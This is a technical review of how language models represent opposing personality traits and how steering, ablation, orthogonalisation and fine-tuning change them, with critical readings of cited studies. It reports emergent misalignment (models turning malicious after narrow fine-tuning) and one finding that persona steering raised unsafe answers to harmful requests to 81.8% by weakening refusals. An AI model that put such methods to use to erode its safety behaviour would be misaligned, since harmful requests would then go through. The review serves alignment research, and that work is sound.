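None of these combinations will appear in the results if the judge scores replies on a single scale from introverted to extraverted. The table shows how a judge might score four replies to the party invitation.

| Reply | One scale (0 is introverted, 100 is extraverted) | Extraversion alone | Introversion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts eagerly and offers to bring friends | 90 | 90 | 5 |
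| Declines in favour of a quiet night alone | 10 | 5 | 90 |
| Asks for the address | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Wants to host the party but dreads talking to anyone | 50 | 75 | 75 |

The last two replies look the same on a single scale, but separate scores for each trait show that the request for an address expresses neither trait and the reluctant host expresses both. The lower of a reply's two scores is a simple measure of joint expression. It is 5 for the request for an address and 75 for the reluctant host.

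Feng and colleagues used both kinds of scoring. When they tested single vectors, the judge scored each pole on its own scale from 0 to 100. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 63.3 for "inventive" and 51.1 for "consistent", the opposite pole of openness. Those scores sum to 114, while the scores for "outgoing" and "solitary" sum to 76. If the two scores were the same scale read from opposite ends, every pair would sum to 100. This is only weak evidence that both poles can appear together, because the two scores came from responses to different sets of questions.

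When they combined vectors, they switched to a questionnaire with one score for each Big Five trait. That works for outgoing plus compassionate, which belong to different traits, and both scores rose as expected. It wouldn't work for outgoing plus solitary, because an unchanged extraversion score could mean that the vectors cancelled, that the responses became unclear, or that the responses expressed both poles.

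Scoring opposing traits separately doesn't help if the judge treats them as two ends of one scale. Zeng and colleagues describe both the low and high ends of each trait. The low end of "somber" includes humour, and the low end of "humorous" is serious. A judge given these descriptions would have reason to lower a response's somber score for every joke. A bleakly funny response could then score poorly on both traits, making them look mutually exclusive because of the instructions. The low end of "optimistic" is realism about risks rather than gloom, so a judge could more easily find a response both optimistic and somber.

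To keep the scores separate, researchers could have the judge score one pole at a time, with no mention of the other, and define 0 as the absence of that pole. They could then test the judge on a recipe, which should score near 0 for both introversion and extraversion, and on a passage that people agree mixes the two, which should score high for both. If the judge gives the mixed passage two middling scores, it is probably still placing both traits on one scale.

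Scoring each sentence as well as the whole response would show whether the model blends the two traits or alternates between them. Suppose responses steered with both vectors score 75 overall for each pole. If each sentence scores 75 for one pole and 5 for the other, and the higher-scoring pole varies between sentences, the model is alternating, which a single axis can explain. If many sentences score high for both poles, and they concern the same facet of extraversion, a single axis is a much less likely explanation.

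## What follows for steering and editing a model's character

Most people who steer a model want only one of two opposing traits. A company might want a conscientious planning assistant, and a game designer might want a careless character. How a model represents the two traits affects which steering methods will work and what side effects they will have.

### Removing a trait or producing its opposite

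Removing a trait from a model's replies is different from producing the opposite trait. Suppose someone asks a model to plan a weekend in Lisbon. A conscientious reply checks the dates, says what to book first and mentions that a museum closes on Mondays. With conscientiousness removed, the reply just names a hotel and a few sights. A careless reply, which shows the opposite trait, puts the flight home before the flight out.

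Subtracting a conscientiousness vector could remove conscientiousness or add carelessness. Suppose a model has separate features for the two traits, written as (conscientious, careless), and its usual replies are at (1, 0). If neutral is (0, 0), the vector from neutral to conscientious is (1, 0). Subtracting it once gives (0, 0), and subtracting it twice gives (−1, 0), which still has no carelessness. The contrastive vector, from careless to conscientious, is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). Subtracting that once gives (0, 1), which is careless. If the model instead has a single axis, with conscientious at 1 and careless at −1, subtracting enough of either vector makes the model careless.

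*Persona Non Grata* gets its low poles by negating contrastive vectors, so its low-conscientiousness characters should be careless whether the model represents opposing traits on one axis or separately. Their carelessness therefore wouldn't be evidence of a single axis. Negating a vector is more likely to stop short of the opposite pole when the vector is measured from neutral, like those of Allbert and colleagues, or contrasts evil with non-evil, like Anthropic's.

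Feng and colleagues added and subtracted a separate vector for each pole in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the judge's scores out of 100, before and after steering with a coefficient of −1 or 1. For each vector, the judge scored only that vector's pole.

| Vector subtracted | Score for that pole | Opposite vector added | Score for that pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 93.5 to 68.9 | Careless | 2.8 to 83.8 |
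| Compassionate | 90.8 to 71.8 | Self-interested | 7.7 to 12.6 |
| Calm | 96.1 to 54.8 | Nervous | 13.0 to 45.6 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 to 23.2 | Solitary | 30.5 to 46.3 |
| Inventive | 63.3 to 42.3 | Consistent | 51.1 to 69.2 |

Subtracting a vector weakened its trait in every row, but these scores don't show whether the opposite trait appeared. The results for dependable and careless suggest that it may not have. If those two vectors were exact opposites of equal length, subtracting one would be the same as adding the other, and the steered model would score 69 for dependability and 84 for carelessness. A reply could hardly deserve both scores. But the vectors may have different lengths, or the two sets of test questions may differ in how easily they bring out each trait. Scoring both sets of replies for both traits would settle whether the opposite trait appeared.

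Some vectors did little when added. The dependable vector raised the score only from 93.5 to 93.7, because the unsteered model was already close to the maximum. With the self-interested vector, the score reached only 20.8 even at double strength, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. Another possible reason is that the vector is short. If the model barely acts self-interested when prompted to, the two averages subtracted to make the vector will be close together, and the same coefficient will have a weaker effect. Scaling all ten vectors to the same length would show whether this trait is harder to induce than the others.

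Feng and colleagues also found that adding the outgoing vector while subtracting the solitary one raised extraversion more than adding the outgoing vector alone. This would happen whether the traits lie on a single axis, where the combination pushes further in the same direction, or are two features, where it strengthens one and weakens the other.

*The Steerable Self* (2026) compares three ways to steer small Llama models towards the high and low poles of the Big Five traits. Adding a contrastive vector worked most consistently in both directions and raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer. Probe steering, which uses the direction a classifier learned for telling high from low, did not reliably change behaviour. Similarly, Frising and Balcells found that directions fitted to trait scores had little effect on open-ended writing. A classifier can use any detectable difference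 between high and low, but later layers may not use that difference to produce text.

The third method, ablation, was also unreliable. It removes an activation's whole component along a direction u of length 1:

new activation = old activation − (old activation · u) × u

Ablating a direction sets the component along it to zero, but zero isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose introverted replies average 3 along the direction, neutral ones 5 and extraverted ones 7. Ablation moves them all to 0, well below the introverted average and perhaps to a value the model never produces on its own. Ablation suits a feature that is at zero when its trait is absent. For an axis with a trait at each end, a researcher who wants neither trait should set the component to its neutral value, 5 in this example.

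### Side effects on other traits

Steering one trait often changes others. If trait vectors overlap, an obvious remedy is to make them orthogonal, so that steering along one doesn't move the activation along another. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (*Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, 2026) tested this in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B by comparing the original vectors, one for each Big Five trait, with five modified sets. The cosines in the table are for Llama.

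| Condition | What happens to the vectors | Largest cosine afterwards, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Above 0.5 |
| Soft whitening | All five change together to reduce their overlap | 0 |
| Greedy | Each loses its overlap with the ones before it | 0 |
| Selective | Pairs lose their overlap only if their cosine is beyond 0.5 in either direction | 0.47 |
| Soft projection | The same pairs lose half their overlap | 0.53 |
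| Hard orthonormalisation | All five change together until they are at right angles | 0 |

For each vector, they steered the model in both directions and subtracted the trait scores at the low end from those at the high end. A judge scored the traits from 1 to 5, so the largest possible difference is 4. The next table shows each vector's effect on its intended trait, followed by its largest effect on any other trait.

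| Trait steered | Llama, baseline | Llama, orthonormal | Ministral, baseline | Ministral, orthonormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.1; agreeableness 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 | 2.2; neuroticism −2.0 | 2.4; agreeableness 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 | 3.1; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.0 |
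| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 | 2.7; neuroticism −3.3 | 2.8; neuroticism −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 | 0.7; extraversion −1.2 | 0.1; extraversion −1.1 |

Making the vectors orthogonal barely helped. The average size of the largest side effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. Some of this drop could be noise, because individual scores differed by up to 0.3 between soft whitening and hard orthonormalisation, which seem to have produced the same vectors. Soft whitening was meant to be gentler, but both methods reduced the cosines to zero.

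When Bhandari and colleagues raised openness, agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion also rose, and neuroticism fell. So someone who subtracts an openness vector to get a conventional character may also get an anxious, unfriendly one. The researchers suggest that the vectors move the model along a broader social axis, but this can't be the whole explanation, because steering Llama towards conscientiousness made it less extraverted.

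Some of these side effects may come from the judge. Each vector's scores are multiples of 1/8, 1/9 or 1/10, and the denominator matches the number of questions that the 44-item Big Five Inventory has for the steered trait. This suggests that the judge rated all five traits from answers to questions about only one. For example, it would have rated the openness vector's effect on neuroticism from ten answers about subjects such as art and ideas. With little evidence about neuroticism, it might infer unhappiness from a dull, closed-minded answer.

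Side effects can also be real even when the vectors are at right angles. Suppose the extraversion vector is (1, 0) and the openness vector is (0, 1), but later layers use both numbers to decide how sociable the text will be:

change in extraversion = 0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number

Adding the openness vector then raises extraversion by 0.8, more than the 0.6 from adding the extraversion vector itself. To avoid this side effect, a researcher would have to make the openness vector orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8), the direction extraversion responds to, instead of to the extraversion vector. The resulting vector, (−0.48, 0.36), pushes only about a third as far along the original openness vector.

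Greedy orthogonalisation reversed the effect of some vectors. In Llama, the conscientiousness vector lowered conscientiousness by 3.0, and the extraversion vector lowered extraversion by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the method processes the vectors. But removing overlap can't reverse a vector, because whatever remains has a dot product of zero or more with the original. Their measure of how much of the original remained went as low as −1.00, which is an exact reversal. The likely cause is that some standard programs for this calculation return vectors with arbitrary signs. Checking that each new vector has a positive cosine with the old one would detect these reversals, which may otherwise make a slider work backwards.

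Orthogonalisation also made the text less fluent. For openness, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to around 4.4 at the high pole and from 3.8 to around 2.8 at the low pole. For extraversion, it fell from 4.9 to 3.8 at the high pole and from 4.3 to 3.6 at the low pole. The scores before orthogonalisation come from an earlier paper by the same group, so differences between the two studies could account for some of the decline. Even in that earlier paper, steering towards a low pole produced less fluent text than steering towards a high one.

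Bhandari and colleagues think that orthogonalisation removes shared components that fluent writing needs. Hoppe and colleagues instead fit each new steering vector to activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. This is a sensible way to deal with one vector disrupting the next, but it doesn't remove associations between traits in the model itself.

Orthogonalisation is a poor choice for two poles of the same trait. In the previous section's example, the extraversion vector was (0.6, 0.8) and the introversion vector was (0.6, −0.8), where the first number represents social topics. Making the introversion vector orthogonal to the extraversion vector changes it to about (0.77, −0.58), which has more of the social-topic component and less introversion. Orthogonalising the negative of a contrastive vector against the original would leave a zero vector.

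Steering can also affect behaviour that no personality test would measure. *Persona Non Grata* gave Llama 3.1 8B a character high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness, then tested it with harmful requests. The share of unsafe responses was 3.8% with a system prompt and 81.8% with steering, even after the researchers matched how strongly the two methods expressed the character on harmless prompts. The conscientiousness vector pointed away from the direction associated with refusing requests, which may help explain the difference.

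If that were the only cause, negating the vector to make a careless character would make refusals more likely. But the steered characters gave unsafe responses 62% of the time on average, compared with 3% for the model without a character, so steering probably weakened refusals in other ways too. The averages were much lower in other models, at 11% for Gemma 3 27B and 3.5% for Qwen3.5 27B.

### Changes that last after training

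Steering affects a model only while someone applies it, but Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to control what a model learns. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait during training and leave it out afterwards. For example, training on bad data would normally change the weights to make the model more evil. Adding the evil vector already produces that shift, so training changes the weights less. In their experiments, this limited unwanted personality changes with little loss of general ability.

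Suppose fitting the training data requires a value of 3 along an introversion vector, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model reaches 3. If researchers add 3 during training, the weights can stay as they are, and the model returns to 0 when the researchers remove the vector. If they add 5, training has to move the model to −2, and it stays there after they remove the vector.

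If a model represents introversion and extraversion as opposite ends of a single axis, −2 on introversion means it is extraverted, so too much preventative steering would create the opposite trait. With separate features, −2 means only that introversion is absent. Researchers could test this by training a model on introverted text with increasing amounts of preventative steering, then scoring it on both traits. They would need a steering vector that measures the difference between introverted and neutral, because training against one that contrasts introversion with extraversion could add extraversion under either representation.

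If opposing traits share weights, deleting the weights that make a model hostile could also make it less able to be agreeable, since both traits may depend on the same computations about how people treat one another. Switching off one of Ye and colleagues' masks would undo the damage, unless the developer had released only the pruned model. Testing an edit therefore requires scoring both the trait the developer wanted to remove and the one they wanted to keep.

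Fine-tuning normally changes weights without deleting them. Its effect on the opposite pole is harder to predict, because training can reach the same everyday behaviour in several ways. Suppose a model's value on an axis from introverted (negative) to extraverted (positive) is:

value = w × input + c

At first, w is 2 and c is 0. An ordinary prompt gives an input of −0.2 and a value of −0.4, and a prompt to act extraverted gives an input of 1 and a value of 2. Suppose training then makes ordinary replies more introverted, lowering their value to −1.

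| What training changes | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to act extraverted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.4 | 2 |
| Lowers c to −0.6 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Raises w to 5 | −1 | 5 |

Training that lowers c and training that raises w produce the same ordinary behaviour. But lowering c makes extraversion harder to bring out, while raising w makes the model respond more strongly to prompts for either introversion or extraversion. If the two traits had separate weights, training one would not necessarily affect the other.

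### The Waluigi conjecture

In 2023 Cleo Nardo proposed on the forum LessWrong that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. Nardo called this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's mischievous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. If the conjecture is right, training a model to be honest and harmless would make it easier for a user to bring out a dishonest, harmful character.

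Nardo gave several reasons to expect this. People often state rules in places where others break them, so a model may learn to associate a rule with its violation. Stories often pair a hero with a villain who is the hero's opposite, or reveal that the hero was a villain all along. It also takes much less information to reverse a character than to describe one. If a character has 20 traits that could each go either way, describing it takes 20 choices, but once a model has learned the character, specifying its opposite takes only one more.

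The argument about information is strongest if the model represents the two characters with the same mechanism and opposite signs. In the example above, raising w would be a Waluigi effect, because the same prompt would produce much more extraversion. Lowering c would do the reverse, so a shared mechanism makes the effect possible but not inevitable.

A direct test would measure how strong the steering must be, or how many prompt examples are needed, to bring out the opposite trait before and after safety training. A control trait would show whether the model had simply become more responsive to instructions in general. Feng and colleagues' results don't include this before-and-after comparison, and they are mixed. Qwen was both very dependable and very compassionate, but it became careless easily and hardly became self-interested at all.

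People who take the conjecture seriously can point to emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A helpful assistant becoming a stereotypical villain after narrow training looks a lot like a Waluigi. However, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found emergent misalignment in models without safety training. Safety training therefore isn't necessary to produce the villain, although it could still make the change easier.

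The same paper found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This is only weak evidence against Nardo's suggestion that a model that switches to the opposite character tends to stay there, because Nardo was mainly concerned with changes during a conversation rather than further training.

Better evidence against the conjecture comes from models trained to have good character before they were given the harmful examples. *Context Awareness* reports that such models resisted moving along the misalignment direction at every layer. The version with the lowest rate of critical misalignment was trained on a written constitution that also covered how to notice conflicting signals and hidden changes of framing. If instilling good traits made their opposites easier to bring out, these models should have been more vulnerable. But the extra training on noticing manipulation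 may have protected them for reasons unrelated to how they represent good and evil.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, 2026) reports that training on fewer than 100 statements about personality traits made a model less harmful, even though the statements didn't mention any harms. If the conjectured effect were strong, we would expect the opposite. This evidence is indirect, though, because a model can become safer on one set of tests and also easier to reverse by some other method.

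### Good and evil in a misaligned model

A model that becomes evil through emergent misalignment may have moved along an existing axis from good to evil, or it may have strengthened a separate evil feature. It could instead have become worse at playing any particular character.

In *Intrinsic Guardrails* (2026), Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped directions for the Big Five, the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) and behaviours such as evil and sycophancy. The relations between these directions were very similar in well-behaved models and in versions corrupted by harmful fine-tuning. Directions from a well-behaved model could control misalignment in the corrupted versions, so the harmful training doesn't seem to have erased the model's representation of personality.

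Surprisingly, ablating the "evil" vector drove misalignment rates above 40%, while amplifying it reduced them to less than 3%. The same pattern appeared with a second direction, named the Semantic Valence Vector. The evil vector therefore seems to contain more than evil, since removing evil alone should have made the model better behaved.

A single axis between good and evil would explain the result. Suppose positive values represent evil and the model's ordinary replies have a value of −3. Ablation sets the value to 0, which is closer to evil. If amplifying means enlarging the existing component, it moves the value from −3 to −6, which is farther from evil. Under this interpretation, the vector works as a guardrail because the component along it in an ordinary reply mostly represents goodness.

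But two separate features could produce the same result. If we write the features as coordinates (good, evil), with ordinary replies at (1, 0), a contrastive evil vector points along (−1, 1), and ablating that direction turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). The model loses half its goodness and gains some evil, even though it has a separate feature for each. Ablating a vector that runs from neutral to evil would better distinguish separate features from a single shared one. With separate features and neutral at (0, 0), that vector is (0, 1), and ablating it wouldn't change (1, 0). Ablating random directions would also be a useful control, since any damage to a model might raise misalignment.

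Using sparse autoencoders, OpenAI found features for misaligned personas that became more active after training on bad advice and helped cause the bad behaviour. A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes a second group of features that counteract it. The two groups could be separate features or opposite halves of one axis, which a non-negative autoencoder would split. Either way, a developer can reduce misalignment by weakening the first group or strengthening the second, though on a split axis both would move the model in the same direction.

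In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They test this by having models answer a questionnaire about moral values as different characters, then measuring how much the answers differ between characters and how much they vary for the same character.

This could be compatible with the stable geometry that Aneja and colleagues found, because a model might keep the same trait directions while becoming worse at using them. But it would affect the remedy. A model that has only moved towards evil might recover if someone steered it back, while one that can no longer maintain characters would probably need more training.

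### Many vectors can have the same effect

Even if adding a vector makes a model more extraverted, that vector may not be how the model represents extraversion. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many other vectors would have the same effect.

For a small push, the effect of a vector v on the model's output is approximately:

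change in output = α × J × v

Here J is a table of numbers that records how sensitive each output is to each number in the activation. Suppose there is a vector n that the later layers ignore, so that J × n = 0. Adding n to the steering vector makes no difference:

J × (v + n) = J × v + J × n = J × v

The same is true of v + 2n, v + 3n and so on. These vectors point in different directions, but nobody could tell them apart by looking at the model's output.

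The argument assumes that the output changes smoothly, that the push is small enough for the approximation to hold and that steering has some effect. Most importantly, it requires directions in the activation that have no effect on the later layers' output. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation, so it has far more rows than columns and may have no such directions. J also changes with the prompt, and two vectors are fully equivalent only if the difference between them has no effect on the output for any prompt.

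Venkatesh and Kurapath support this assumption by showing that activations vary mainly in a few directions. They count between 57 and 63 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. But they used only 200 prompts, which can't reveal more than 200 directions of variation. The model may also still use directions in which its activations vary little, and they acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

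Their main experiment doesn't depend on this. They made contrastive vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, added a random vector at right angles to each one, and used text classifiers to compare the results on 100 prompts. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. It averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With two independent sets of 100 scores, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.11, so the random vectors made almost no detectable difference to the traits.

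The equivalence was weaker in some other tests. In comparisons of performance across different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but d divides by the spread, so greater variance should make d smaller.

The models' outputs weren't identical either. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering changed the scores for possible next tokens by a distance of 113. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length changed them by another 118, though it barely changed the trait classifiers' results. The evidence therefore supports the claim that different vectors can have much the same effect on a trait while changing the text in other ways, which is narrower than the theorem's claim.

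Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared contrastive vectors with the directions along which activations varied most. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on trait scores were similar, with d below 0.27. The cosine of −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, could just as well be 0.54, because a direction of greatest variation has no natural sign. If the two vectors really did steer in partly opposite directions and produced the same sentiment, the simplest explanation may be that neither had much effect on it.

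Vectors that successfully steer a model toward opposite traits can have almost any angle between them. Suppose the second number in an activation has no effect on a model's output. The vectors (1, 0) for extraversion and (−1, 0) for introversion have a cosine of −1. The vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 2) would steer the model equally well, but their cosine is 0.6.

A measured cosine between two trait vectors is still informative, because the vectors come from averages of the model's own activations. But those averages can include parts that have no effect on behaviour. Researchers could break each vector into parts, steer with each part and compare only the ones that change the trait. They would still need to check in the activations whether the model uses those parts when it expresses the trait without steering.

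### Choosing an intervention

The table matches possible representations of two opposing traits with suitable interventions. More than one row can apply to the same model, since the two traits could be opposite ends of one axis and also depend on the same weights.

| How the model represents the two poles | Suitable intervention | Side effect to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Two ends of one axis | Add or subtract a single vector, and stop at the neutral value to remove a trait | Going past neutral produces the opposite trait |
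| Two separate features | Change each feature separately, or use a contrastive vector to replace one trait with the other | Reducing one trait may leave the model bland, and a contrastive vector changes both traits at once |
| Similar vectors with a large shared component | Steer with the difference between the poles | A vector measured from neutral may mostly change the topic or make the model play a character |
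| Mostly different neurons | Raise or silence the neurons for one pole | Other abilities that use the same neurons may suffer |
| Mostly different weights | Apply a mask for one pole | Pruning may damage general abilities and make the other pole unavailable until someone removes the mask |
| Mostly the same weights | Use prompts or steering, or fine-tune and then test both poles | Deleting weights weakens both traits, and fine-tuning can make the opposite trait either easier or harder to elicit |
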